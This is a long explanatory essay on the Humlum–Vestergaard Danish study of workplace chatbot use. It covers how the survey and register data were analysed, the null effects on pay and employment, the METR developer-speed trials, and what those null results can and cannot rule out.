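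To reduce the problem, the researchers look separately at people who already reported using chatbots in 2023. They add that exact adoption dates would help less than one might expect, because people take up the tool in stages, trying it, forgetting about it, and coming back when a colleague shows them something useful.

### Workers' reports of their employer's policy

Humlum and Vestergaard rely on employees' reports to sort workplaces into those that encourage chatbots and those that don't, but employees don't always know their employer's policy. In 2024, about 18% said they did not know it, and another 13% said there was none. Either answer may come from someone who missed the announcement of a policy.

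The researchers invited everyone in an occupation at a workplace, so they could check workers' reports of encouragement against their colleagues' reports. For each worker, they calculated the share of other respondents in the same occupation and workplace who reported encouragement. About 17,000 workers had at least one such colleague. There were often only two or three, so one person's answer could change the share a lot, and the researchers pulled extreme values towards the occupation's average. Colleagues largely agreed. Workers were 88 percentage points more likely to report encouragement if all their colleagues did than if none did.

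The researchers then repeated their comparisons using only the part of each worker's answer that colleagues' reports could predict. This removes errors that a worker's colleagues don't share.

| Difference between encouraged and other workers | Own report | Colleagues' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Ever used a chatbot for work | 36 points | 73 points |
| Use one daily | 14 points | 22 points |
| Users who report saving time | 10 points | 5 points |
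| Users who report new kinds of task | 4.5 points | 11 points |

The differences in use and new tasks grew, as one would expect if individual mistakes had been shrinking them. Part of the increase may also come from people learning from one another in offices where everyone reports encouragement. The difference in reported time savings, however, halved and is no longer distinguishable from zero. A plausible reason is that people who like chatbots both notice their employer's encouragement and give generous estimates of the benefits. The link between encouragement and time savings in the main results may therefore partly reflect how much people like chatbots.

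Humlum and Vestergaard also repeated their employment comparisons between workplaces using the colleagues' reports, and the estimates barely changed. This check addresses individual errors about policy but not errors that a whole office shares, for example when management approved chatbots in a memo that staff did not read.

### One answer for a whole firm

The IT manager or another senior IT professional usually answers the EU's firm survey, which Statistics Denmark's survey follows. Bonin and colleagues give three reasons to believe these answers. Firms that report using AI one year strongly tend to report it again the next. Adopting firms also employ more people in occupations that score as exposed to AI on a separate index by the economists Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans. And about half of the adopters say that AI has not yet been profitable, which firms would be unlikely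 to say if they were boasting.

Consistent answers from year to year make carelessness unlikely, but an IT manager who doesn't know that the sales team uses ChatGPT this year may not know next year either. Reported adoption matches exposure to AI, which suggests that the reported adopters are the right kind of firm. That match doesn't identify a law firm that answers no even though many of its employees use AI unofficially. Firms' candour about profits counts against exaggeration, though it would also fit firms that ran one small pilot and counted as adopters from then on.

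Around the start of 2024, 40% of the workers surveyed had used ChatGPT for work, but only 28% of firms reported using any AI, so unofficial use must have been common among firms that answered no. Counting these firms as non-adopters makes sense when studying what happens after a firm decides to adopt AI, because an employee's private ChatGPT account is not the firm's decision, but it is an error when studying how AI affects employment regardless of who introduced it.

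On the second reading, with the same shares as in the worked example, the true gap would be about 15%, larger than the central bank's 11%. Random misclassification therefore cannot explain why Bonin and colleagues found an effect, but errors related to growth could. For instance, a manager who has stopped hiring may be more inclined to report that the firm is using AI, because that is a more flattering explanation than weak sales.

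### Counting firms and counting workers

Workers and firms in the same European country sometimes report different levels of AI use. *From Exposure to Adoption* compares interviews with workers in 2024 with the firm survey for the same year. Slovenian firms reported about as much AI use as German and Austrian ones, but Slovenian workers reported roughly half as much as German and Austrian workers. In Italy, Portugal and Serbia, fewer workers also reported using generative AI than the firms' answers would suggest. The researchers attribute this to firms running AI in systems that employees never see, such as software that sorts invoices. In a smaller number of cases, many workers used AI but few firms reported it, which is consistent with staff using chatbots on their own initiative.

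How a survey frames its question can matter as much. Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds* (2026) reports a European Central Bank survey in which almost 90% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, as did 60% of firms with fewer than ten. The EU's official survey excludes firms with fewer than ten employees, and its average for the rest is only about 20%. The bank's economists note that a firm can use AI without investing in it, since many tools are available online. A survey that counts any use will find far more of it than one in which managers tick technologies on a list.

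US figures are just as far apart. A quarter of businesses use AI, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), a Fortune article that draws on Census Bureau surveys. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of employees used it at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026).

All three figures can be right. For example, if nine shops with five employees each don't use AI and one insurance company with 200 employees does, only 10% of the firms use AI, but 82% of the workers are employed by a firm that does. Neither percentage measures how many of the insurer's staff ever open the tool.

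### How much time users say they save

Danish users reported modest time savings, averaging 2.8% of working hours in the May 2025 version of Humlum and Vestergaard's paper and 3.0% in the 2026 version. Both averages cover only people who have used a chatbot for work.

The researchers calculated the percentage from two multiple-choice questions. One asked how much time users saved on the days they used a chatbot, with the options less than 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, or more than an hour. The other asked how often they used one. The researchers counted the time answers as 7.5, 37.5 and 90 minutes and spread those minutes over all working days according to how often the person used a chatbot. For an eight-hour day, saving 37.5 minutes every day comes to 7.8% of working time, and saving as much once a week comes to 1.6%. For someone who has used a chatbot "a few times", which the researchers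 took to mean four times a year, the figure is about 0.1%.

The average depends heavily on the guess of 90 minutes for an open-ended category. Reported savings also vary widely by occupation, from 0.7% for teachers to 5.6% for software developers and 6.1% for marketing professionals.

The survey's wording also favors reports of saved time. It asked which *benefits* people had experienced and offered saved time as one of them. Nobody could answer that the chatbot had slowed them down, so the average could not have been negative. The researchers also didn't subtract time spent on new work caused by AI, and the people who reported the largest savings were the most likely to report such work. The company survey in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* handled this better by asking whether each tool had saved or added time that week. It also asked whether AI had enabled work that the employee would otherwise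 not have done, since time "saved" on that work doesn't give the firm any hours back.

Controlled trials in some of the same occupations have often found productivity gains above 15%. Humlum and Vestergaard attribute the difference partly to the trials' focus on occupations with the most to gain, and partly to the fact that few workers get the support that trial participants receive. Another reason is arithmetical, since a 15% saving on tasks that fill a fifth of the week is 3% of the week.

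Humlum and Vestergaard note that a representative US survey found similar average time savings. But both surveys rely on people's own estimates, so both could be wrong if respondents misjudge their savings in the same way.

### When developers misjudged their own speed

The best evidence that people misjudge how much time AI saves them comes from a trial by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes 16 programmers who had contributed regularly to large, long-established software projects for five years on average. They listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, for each task, whether the programmer could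 use AI. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and the Claude models of early 2025.

The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they estimated that it had saved them 20%. But the tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Experts in economics had predicted a saving of 39%, and experts in machine learning 38%.

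The programmers also reported the measured times themselves, task by task, while the researchers recorded many of their screens. But reporting how long a task took is much easier than estimating how long it would have taken without AI. The Danish questionnaire asked people to make that harder estimate from memory, for an average day.

Sixteen developers working on software they knew intimately are a poor guide to office clerks, and METR did not present the slowdown as general. In a note on how it had communicated the findings, METR (2025) wrote that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a much more robust takeaway than the claim that AI slows developers down. The finding about poor estimates also applies better to Denmark, though the size of the error does not carry over. If Danish users also overestimate their time savings, the real figure is below 3%, and employers had less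 of a gain to pass on as pay. The pay estimates would not change, because they don't use the reported savings.

Later results suggest that the slowdown has not lasted. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut the returning programmers' time by 18% and the new recruits' time by 4%, but both intervals include zero. The interval runs from a 38% saving to a 9% loss for the returning programmers, and from a 15% saving to a 9% loss for the new recruits.

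METR calls these figures very weak evidence of how large the change has been, because the programmers had begun to avoid working without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding jobs that would take 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI. The trial therefore missed the tasks on which AI probably saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and programmers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more now than it did in early 2025.

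Programmers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up have risen much faster than the measured speedups. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can increase more than value because people take on extra tasks that AI makes quick but that matter little, such as an attractive dashboard for data that only one person will look at.

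METR doubts that even the lower figures are right. Only about 2% of the people it contacted by e-mail replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. Its staff closely read the answers of the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. They could look at published work for two of the seven, and were confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees, many of whom knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey.

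## Comparing users with non-users: the Humlum–Vestergaard results

People may misjudge how much time a chatbot saves them, but their employers report their pay to the tax authority every month. Humlum and Vestergaard linked about 24,800 answers from their 2024 survey to those reports and traced each person's pay, hours and occupation through December 2024. About 14,800 of these people had used a chatbot for work. The researchers compared these users with non-users, then compared workplaces that encourage chatbot use with those that don't.

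### The monthly regression

The main calculation is a regression, a formula whose unknown numbers a computer chooses so that the formula fits the data as closely as possible. For the pay of person *i* in month *t* it reads:

log(payᵢₜ) = αᵢ + λₜ · Xᵢ + βₜ · Aᵢ + εᵢₜ

Pay enters as a logarithm, so that small differences read as percentages: a β of 0.02 means about 2%.

The term αᵢ is the person fixed effect, a constant for each individual. It accounts for everything about a person that stays the same over the period, such as talent, schooling or skill at finding well-paying employers. Including it prevents a lawyer's already high pay from being counted as an effect of using ChatGPT.

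Xᵢ contains the occupation for which the person was surveyed, along with age, gender and potential work experience as of 2022. λₜ gives these traits a new weight every month, which produces the occupation-by-month controls. If a new agreement raises every teacher's pay by 3% in April, the April weight for teachers absorbs the rise, so it isn't attributed to chatbot use. The age weights matter too, because young people's pay usually grows faster and they are more likely to use chatbots.

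Aᵢ is 1 for users and 0 for the comparison group. βₜ is the change in users' pay relative to November 2022, minus the corresponding change for the comparison group. Each month has its own β, but the researchers set the one for November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to zero as the base. The β values before that month show the pre-trend, and those after it show any effect. εᵢₜ is the remaining variation in pay, from causes such as a bonus or a spell of parental leave.

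Each β is thus a difference-in-differences, adjusted for how pay typically changed among people with the same occupation, age, gender and experience.

The comparison group consists of roughly 8,000 non-users whose employers do not encourage chatbots. Some of these employers allow the tools without promoting them, some forbid them, and some have no policy that the staff know of. Non-users whose employers encourage chatbots would make a worse comparison group, because their employers might share gains from the tools among all staff or give non-users extra checking work. When Humlum and Vestergaard looked separately at non-users with encouraging employers, their pay had followed a similar trend to that of other non-users.

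Colleagues' pay tends to move together, so ten accountants in one office provide less information than ten accountants in ten offices. The researchers account for this by clustering: when they calculate confidence intervals, they treat workers in the same occupation at the same workplace as one group.

A pooled version of the regression replaces the monthly estimates with two, one for 2023 (including December 2022) and one for 2024. It also includes a separate linear trend for users, because their pay was already growing slightly faster than non-users' before ChatGPT. The pooled estimates subtract this trend but the monthly ones don't, which also matters when comparing the two Danish studies.

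### A pay gap older than the chatbots

Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than people in the comparison group with the same occupation, age, gender and experience, and users without encouragement earned about 4% more. Both groups already had that lead before November 2022, and it did not grow afterwards.

Economists had a similar argument about computers. In *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (1993), Alan Krueger documented that people who used computers at work in the 1980s earned more than people who did not. John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke replied in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited: Have Pencils Changed the Wage Structure Too?* (1997) that people who used pencils at work also earned more, though nobody thinks pencils were the reason. Better-paid jobs tend to be desk jobs, where people use pencils, computers and now chatbots. The Danish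 registers also record the same people's pay before chatbots existed, which a single comparison of users and non-users leaves out.

The month-by-month estimates rule out changes in users' pay larger than 3%, and the pooled estimates rule out changes larger than 2%, or 800 kroner a month for someone earning 40,000. The pooled range is narrower mainly because the pooled estimates average over a year and remove the earlier drift.

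Unchanged earnings could hide offsetting changes, such as a higher hourly wage for fewer hours, so Humlum and Vestergaard also ran the regression for hourly wages and for hours. They found no change in either. They also checked whether users were more or less likely to have a job at all, and found no difference. The earnings regression cannot detect this because it uses the logarithm of earnings, which is undefined for a month without pay. Among the surveyed workers, however, the employment check could miss some job losses. Everyone invited had a job in one of the 11 occupations when the researchers drew the sample in June 2024, so the sample excluded anyone who had lost such a job to a chatbot in 2023 and not found another. The workplace comparisons below address that gap.

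People choose whether to use a chatbot, and someone expecting a promotion might be more or less inclined to try one. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore also compared all workers whose employers encourage chatbots with all other workers, whether or not they personally use one, because an employer's policy is less likely to depend on one employee's career. They again found no difference in earnings or hours.

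That comparison is safer but less sensitive. Encouraged workers were only 36 percentage points more likely than others to have used a chatbot. If using one raised pay by 5%, the average pay of encouraged workers would rise by only about 1.8% relative to others, which is close to the smallest effect the study can detect. The comparison also depends on encouragement affecting pay only through chatbot use. An employer that promoted chatbots and cut the bonus pool in the same year would bias the comparison.

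### Daily users and single occupations

An average near zero might still hide gains for a minority, so Humlum and Vestergaard looked at the people most likely to have gained. Around 4,000 respondents used a chatbot every day. About one user in six said it saved more than an hour on each day of use. Others had started within ChatGPT's first year, reported better or more creative work, or had taken on new tasks because of AI. Some had employers that encouraged chatbot use, provided a company chatbot and offered training. Pay did not change differently in any of these groups than in the comparison group.

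This is hard to reconcile with the usual theories of pay. Users without any encouragement should have gained if the market rewards workers' own skill with the tools, and encouraged users should have gained if employers reward only the tools they endorse, but neither group did. Fixed pay scales don't fully explain this, since software developers and marketing professionals mostly negotiate their pay locally and report the largest time savings, yet the estimates for them are no different from those for teachers. One possible explanation is that people accept unchanged pay for more pleasant work. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest another, that some may overestimate how much the chatbot helps them, which METR's trial with programmers makes easy to believe.

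The paper reports no significant effect on pay in any of the 11 occupations, with most estimates near zero. Its charts omit journalists, of whom only about 325 took part. The confidence intervals for single occupations are much wider than the overall one, and the researchers advise caution in interpreting them. In the May 2025 version, the occupation estimates generally ruled out only effects larger than 6%.

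The width of the intervals depends mostly on sample size. About 630 customer support staff took part, compared with more than 6,400 teachers. An interval narrows with the square root of the sample size, so if pay were equally variable in both jobs, the interval for customer support would be about three times as wide as the one for teachers. These data could easily miss a 3% fall in the pay of customer support staff, even though experiments have found clear gains from chatbots in that job. The claim that chatbots didn't change pay in any occupation is therefore much less well supported than the claim about the average.

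### What workers thought had happened to their pay

Humlum and Vestergaard also asked respondents directly whether AI chatbots had affected their earnings, and if so by how much. Among users, 97.7% reported no effect, as did 99.5% of non-users.

The follow-up question offered ranges, which the researchers coded as 2.5% for a change of up to 5%, 10% for 5–15%, and 20% for anything larger. Across all users, the great majority of whom saw no change, the average perceived gain was about 0.2% where employers encouraged chatbots and 0.05% where they did not. Software developers whose employers encouraged chatbots had the highest average, just under 0.5%, while journalists on average thought they had lost about 0.2%.

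These answers are useful because they don't depend on the choice of a comparison group. They also make it less likely that the flat average comes from large gains and losses that cancel out, since hardly anybody reported either. They can't settle the matter, though, because someone who was refused a rise, or who would have received a larger one without chatbots, has no way of knowing that chatbots were the reason. Non-users in particular could have lost pay growth because of chatbots without connecting the two.

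Humlum and Vestergaard (May 2025) used the same kind of answers to estimate pass-through, the share of saved time that turns into earnings. People who reported larger time savings also tended to report slightly larger pay gains, which implied a pass-through of only 3–7%. On that estimate, a worker who saved a tenth of their hours would have gained 0.3–0.7% in pay. Pass-through was higher where employers encouraged chatbots. These estimates are at the low end of earlier research on other kinds of productivity gain, which includes estimates of 5–15% for firm-level gains and, in Sweden, 26% for worker-specific gains.

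The researchers cautioned that the 3–7% estimate rests on self-reports and that the register data were not precise enough to confirm it. If people's reports of their time savings contain a lot of random error, the link between savings and pay will look weaker than it is, just as misclassification shrinks a measured effect. The estimate does not appear in the main text of the 2026 version.

### Users who changed occupation

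One outcome in the registers did differ between chatbot users and non-users. Between November 2022 and December 2024, the time users worked in their latest occupation rose by about 4% of a full-time equivalent relative to non-users.

For this measure, the researchers take each person's occupation in December 2024 and record how many hours the person worked in that occupation in each earlier month. Someone who has been in IT support throughout counts as one full-time equivalent in every month. A shop assistant who moved into IT support in March 2023 counts as zero until then and as one afterwards. In a group with many recent arrivals, hours therefore climb towards the end of the period. A difference of 4% means roughly four extra full-time arrivals for every hundred users.

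The gap between users and non-users on this measure was flat before November 2022 and grew steadily afterwards. So users do not seem to have always changed jobs more than others, and this result, unlike the 9% pay gap, did not exist before chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard also take this result as a sign that their method can detect an effect where there is one.

The pooled regression gives a much smaller estimate, 1.3% of a full-time equivalent, because the change builds up gradually and the trend that the regression subtracts absorbs part of it. The same regression gives 4.1% for people who use a chatbot daily and 4.0% for those who report large time savings. The estimates vary little with the employer's policy, from 1.1% to 1.9% across combinations of encouragement, company chatbots and training. Switching appears to be related to a person's own use of the tools rather than to the employer's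 policy.

The link is strongest among IT support staff and, less clearly, office clerks. Workers in both jobs have some freedom to choose their tools and need no formal qualification. There is little sign of the link among financial advisors and customer support staff, who mostly work inside established IT systems, and none among teachers and accountants, who need years of prior education.

One explanation is that chatbots helped people into these jobs. Experiments have repeatedly found that chatbots help novices more than experts, and a clerk who can ask ChatGPT how to reset a network printer may feel ready to apply for a support job sooner. The economist David Autor has argued that generative AI could open skilled work to more people in this way. It is equally possible that changing jobs led people to use chatbots, since someone new to a job has many questions and may not want to ask a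 colleague all of them. People reported their chatbot use in late 2024, when most of the switches had already happened, so the survey doesn't show which explanation is right, and Humlum and Vestergaard don't rule out either.

Humlum and Vestergaard think the absence of an effect among teachers and accountants supports a real link between chatbots and newcomers' skills. But it doesn't help much in deciding which causes which. Few people switch from other occupations into professions that require a degree, so there would be few newcomers to observe under either explanation.

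The register data on occupation switches also call for caution. Firms seldom update an existing employee's occupation code, so one would expect most recorded switches to come with a change of employer. Yet chatbot use is only weakly related to moving between workplaces. Users may more often change role within the same firm and get a new code, or some of the recorded movement may come from how employers maintain their codes.

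These switchers' earnings grew 12 percentage points faster between November 2022 and December 2024 than those of all other Danish workers who had a job in both months. The comparison is not restricted to non-users who also switched, and it does not adjust for age. People often change occupation for better pay, and younger people switch more often and their earnings rise faster, so much of the gap would probably have appeared without chatbots.

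The definition of a switcher may add to it. The researchers count users as having switched if they worked more hours in their December 2024 occupation than they had in that same occupation in November 2022. Taken literally, that includes a student who went from part-time to full-time office work in the same occupation, whose earnings would rise steeply from the extra hours alone.

Switchers moved to occupations with higher average pay, 0.53 standard deviations above the economy-wide average compared with 0.46 before, but this accounts for only about 3 of the 12 points. Their new occupations were also somewhat more exposed to AI than their old ones, which were already well above average in exposure.

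Even if chatbots caused all the extra switching and the earnings gains that came with it, they would raise users' average earnings by only about half a point, because there were just four extra switchers per hundred users, each gaining 12 points. That is well within the 2% that the pay estimates do not rule out, so the results on switching and on average pay are compatible.

### Workplaces that encourage chatbots

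The survey of workers could not show whether employers were cutting jobs, because it did not include people without jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore switched from individuals to workplaces. The register records each workplace's whole staff every month, so the data include people who later left. They ran the same regression, but Aᵢ now marks a workplace where employees report that the employer encourages chatbots, instead of a person who uses them. The main figures cover only the occupation for which a workplace was sampled, so accountants at workplaces with encouragement are compared with accountants at workplaces without it.

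Total hours at encouraging workplaces did not change relative to the others, and the estimates rule out a difference larger than 2%. The wage bill did not change either. Nor did employment across the whole workplace, so encouraging firms were not keeping their accountants while cutting receptionists.

A firm could replace experienced staff with cheaper or more technically minded recruits without changing its total hours. To check for this, the researchers followed incumbents, the people who had worked at the same workplace from January 2021 to November 2022, even if they later left. Incumbents at encouraging workplaces worked as many hours as incumbents elsewhere and were no more likely to have left their occupation.

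Hiring and departures had not changed either, and the confidence intervals exclude monthly differences greater than 0.5% of employment. Differences within that limit could still add up. An office of 200 people that hired one fewer person each month, with departures unchanged, would be 6% smaller after a year. The 2% limit on total hours rules out a gradual decline of that size.

Use was highest in workplaces that provided a company chatbot and training as well as encouragement, but their employment record did not differ detectably from that of other workplaces. No single occupation showed a significant effect, though here too the confidence intervals are wide.

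### Jobs for 22- to 25-year-olds

In Denmark, jobs for early-career workers, defined in this study as people aged 22 to 25, have declined in software development, legal work, marketing and other occupations. Some economists suspect that AI is taking over entry-level work. Unlike comparisons based on exposure to AI, the Danish data can show whether the decline was steeper at employers that had adopted it.

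The share of early-career workers at encouraging workplaces moved in line with the share at other workplaces, and the confidence interval excludes differences greater than a third of a percentage point. In October 2022 these workers held about 8% of the jobs in the 11 occupations. In an office of 1,000 people, that would be about 80 workers, and the largest decline relative to other workplaces that is consistent with the data would be a little over three.

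Humlum and Vestergaard use this limit to calculate how much of the overall decline chatbots could explain. About 43% of workers are in workplaces that encourage chatbots. Suppose, as the worst case, that every one of those workplaces had cut its early-career share by the full 0.33 points that the interval permits. The share across all workplaces would then have fallen by

0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points.

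The actual fall between October 2022 and December 2024 was about 0.6 points. Encouraging chatbot use could therefore explain at most a little under a quarter of it, and the best estimate is that it explains almost none.

The 0.6-point fall seems to describe the 11 occupations combined, not the whole country, because the 8% starting share the researchers quote matches their overall figure. The occupations employed about 425,000 people in October 2022, about 34,000 of them aged 22 to 25. The fall equals roughly 2,600 jobs, of which chatbots could account for at most about 600.

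The calculation limits only the part of the fall specific to workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, so it would miss a hiring freeze by employers everywhere in anticipation of AI. Humlum and Vestergaard name such freezes, along with the general state of the economy, as possible causes of the fall. The result does rule out the simple explanation that offices adopting chatbots stopped hiring juniors while other offices carried on as before.

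### From the 2025 version to the 2026 version

Press coverage and other studies often cite the May 2025 version of the paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. The March 2026 revision has a new title, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, but the same National Bureau of Economic Research working paper number. The two are versions of one study, so citing them as separate confirmations would count the same evidence twice.

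| | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Register data run to | June 2024 | December 2024 |
| Users compared with | All non-users | Non-users without employer encouragement |
| Users' pay lead before adjusting for the past | 7% | 9% encouraged, 4% not encouraged |
| Pay effects ruled out, pooled | Above 1% | Above 2% |
| Pay effects ruled out, month by month | Above 2% | Above 3% |
| Workplaces compared by | Share of staff using chatbots | Employer encouragement |
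| Occupational switching | Not reported | About 4% of an FTE |
| Workers aged 22 to 25 | Not reported | No difference in their share |

Adding six months of register data, for the second half of 2024, did not change the null result for pay. The earlier version had argued that its window was not too short because workers still reported unchanged pay in November 2024. The new data support that argument, though they are only a modest test of it.

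The limit on pay effects nevertheless doubled, from 1% to 2%, because the range around the estimates widened. The estimates still centre on zero, so the change doesn't mean that an effect had begun to appear. The smaller comparison group explains only a little of the widening, as it leaves out fewer than one non-user in five. A likelier cause is that the newer regression estimates 2023 and 2024 separately, so each estimate draws on fewer months. The pooled calculation also projects users' earlier pay trend forward, and a projection becomes less certain the further ahead it goes.

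The two limits for workplaces can't be compared directly, because one is for a higher share of users and the other is for encouragement. In 2025 the researchers ruled out effects on hours and wage bills larger than 1% for a workplace whose share of users was one standard deviation, or 20 percentage points, higher. If the effect grows in proportion to use, this amounts to 5% for a workplace that goes from no users to all users. In 2026 they ruled out effects larger than 2% for encouragement, which goes with about 36 points more use, or roughly 5.5% on the same scale. The later comparison is nearly as precise as the earlier one, and encouragement is closer to what employers decide.

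Between 2025 and 2026, the framing changed more than the estimates did. In the 2025 abstract, Humlum and Vestergaard concluded that their findings "challenge narratives of imminent labor market transformation", and they explained the results by modest time savings that barely reached people's pay. The 2026 abstract ends with the claim that technological change "reshapes work well before it surfaces in earnings or hours". In their accompanying summary, Humlum says that the changes "have not yet surfaced in workers' paychecks", where "yet" suggests that they will.

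New data alone did not cause this change of emphasis. An abstract written between the two versions already included the later data, the 2% limit and the switching result, but in it Humlum and Vestergaard still wrote of challenging "narratives of imminent disruption". The finding that chatbots had created new tasks for some workers was also already in the 2025 version.

In 2026, Humlum and Vestergaard conjectured that firms absorb the technology by rearranging work. In their account, employees spend the time they save on other tasks, including new ones such as checking AI output, which reduces the pressure to change pay or staffing. This fits the finding that people who reported larger time savings were also more likely to report new tasks. But more than four in five users reported no extra work from chatbots, and those who did report new AI tasks saw no change in pay.

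Humlum and Vestergaard also liken the pattern to the productivity J-curve, in which a major technology at first takes effort in training and reorganisation and raises productivity only later. The Danish data fit this comparison, but they would also fit a technology that saved office workers about 3% of their time and never much more. The two explanations imply different effects after December 2024, when the study's register data end.

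## What a null result can and cannot rule out

Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from Humlum and Vestergaard's null results. The economist Tyler Cowen posted the 2025 abstract on his blog, Marginal Revolution, with the comment "Slow takeoff, people, slow takeoff", meaning that AI would change the economy gradually. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel opened a GreaterWrong forum thread about the paper and asked whether anyone believed such small effects, given the enormous difference chatbots had made to colleagues' work.

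A null result rules out only effects that the study could have detected, during the months it covers and among the people it follows.

### How large a pay gain to expect

Suppose the time savings that workers reported are real. In the 2025 version of the paper, users saved 2.8% of their working hours on average. How much of that should appear in their pay depends on pass-through, which earlier studies of firm-level gains put at 5–15%. The expected pay rise is therefore between

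2.8% × 5% ≈ 0.14% and 2.8% × 15% ≈ 0.42%.

For someone earning 40,000 kroner a month, a wage change of 0.14% to 0.42% is 56 to 168 kroner. The pooled estimates rule out only changes above 2%, or 800 kroner. Nearly all other assumptions about pass-through also give figures well inside that limit.

| Basis for the pass-through rate | Pass-through | Expected pay gain |
|---|---|---|
| Danish workers' own reports, 2025 version | 3–7% | 0.08–0.20% |
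| Earlier studies of firm-level gains | 5–15% | 0.14–0.42% |
| Swedish estimate for a worker's own gains | 26% | 0.73% |
| Fully competitive labour market | 100% | 2.8% |

Only the last row exceeds 2%. The study therefore rules out pass-through above about 70% (2 ÷ 2.8), a rate far higher than economists have usually measured.

The study had little statistical power, or chance of detecting a real effect, for a pay gain as small as 0.42%. A limit of 2% on either side of zero implies a standard error of about 1%, so a true 0.42% gain would produce a significant result only about 7% of the time, compared with 5% if there were no effect. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 46 times as many respondents, or more than 1.1 million, but the 11 occupations employed only about 425,000 people.

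Humlum and Vestergaard noted in 2025 that the time savings, though modest, were large enough for their study to rule out an equal rise in pay. This was also true of software developers and marketing professionals whose employers encouraged AI use. These workers reported saving about 7% of their hours. But the study could not rule out a smaller rise in pay.

The results for heavy users are more informative. Someone who saves 90 minutes every day saves almost 19% of an eight-hour day. If 5–15% of that saving passed through to pay, pay would rise by 0.9–2.8%, which a study of this size might detect. People who reported saving more than an hour per day of use had no unusual pay growth. However, they are a small group, so the estimate for them is less precise, and not all of them used a chatbot daily.

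The null result on pay is not evidence that chatbots are useless, because ordinary wage-setting predicts it whether they save 3% of working time or none. It is more informative about the fear that chatbots would push users' pay down. Workers' pay reflects only part of a productivity gain, but nothing comparable limits a loss, and the data rule out a fall of more than 2% relative to non-users.

### Why the argument does not cover jobs

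An employer who passes on little of a productivity gain as higher pay can still use all of it to employ fewer people. If a team can do the same work in 2.8% fewer hours and the firm has no use for more output, the firm can cut the team's hours by 2.8% without negotiating pay. Whether it does depends on how much more it can sell and how many new tasks AI creates, as the first section explained.

Employment can change while pay does not, so a null result for pay is no reason to expect one for jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found a 16% relative fall in employment among US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, but little adjustment in pay. The central bank's economists likewise found an effect on employment in Denmark and none on wages.

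Humlum and Vestergaard's null result for jobs comes from comparing workplaces that encourage chatbot use with workplaces that don't, and use differs only modestly between them. Many people use chatbots without encouragement, so encouraged workers are only about 35 percentage points more likely to be users. If users save 3% of their hours, encouraging workplaces save about 0.35 × 3% ≈ 1% more hours than others. Even if employers turned all of those hours into job cuts, employment would be only about 1% lower at encouraging workplaces. The study cannot rule that out, because it excludes only differences above 2%. The true difference in hours saved is probably somewhat larger, because encouraged users also report greater benefits.

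The result for early-career workers is more informative. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, compared it with the time saved. Workers aged 22 to 25 held about 8% of the jobs, and the data exclude a fall in that share of more than 0.33 points at workplaces that encouraged AI use. If the number of older workers stayed the same, a fall of 0.33 points would mean losing about 0.36% of all jobs, roughly a third of the extra 1% of hours saved. So employers turned at most about a third of the saved time into cuts in junior jobs.

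This calculation assumes that people who use chatbots because their employer encourages them save as much time as the average user. If the difference in use between the two kinds of workplace is smaller, the limit rises to 40–43%. Losing 0.36% of all jobs would also mean losing about 4.5% of junior jobs, so a small effect on total employment can be a much larger one for young workers.

Meng and Chen mainly examine US studies that compare occupations by their exposure to AI and find no relative fall in employment. Workers in US surveys save about 0.36 hours for each hour they spend using AI. If all of that time became job cuts, employment would fall by about 0.36% for every 1% of working time spent with AI. Meng and Chen re-estimated two of the US comparisons and found that the data are consistent with falls of up to 0.39% in one and 0.45% in the other, so neither rules out that every saved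 hour became an hour of lost employment.

A variant of the first comparison seemed to exclude the benchmark when it used 499 simulated draws, but with almost two million draws the limit moved just past the benchmark. The researchers also chose several steps of the calculation after seeing the relevant results. The limits are therefore approximate, but they show how little a null result excludes when AI saves only 1–2% of all working hours.

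### Data that end in December 2024

One commenter in the GreaterWrong thread objected that the study can only show past changes. Another critic noted on the website of EIG, a US think tank, that the Danish data run only until 2024. This critic had helped with a UK study that found weaker hiring for jobs more exposed to AI, even within the same firm.

The tools have changed since 2024, when most Danish users typed questions into ChatGPT. AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, can now finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day. Use of generative AI has also grown, from 4.1% of Americans' working hours in late 2024 to 6.3% in mid-2026, according to the surveys that Meng and Chen draw on.

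Humlum and Vestergaard point to the flat monthly pay estimates and the results for early users as signs that the null result is not just due to too little time having passed. These findings are good evidence that no effect on pay was building by the end of 2024, but they don't help predict the effect of later tools.

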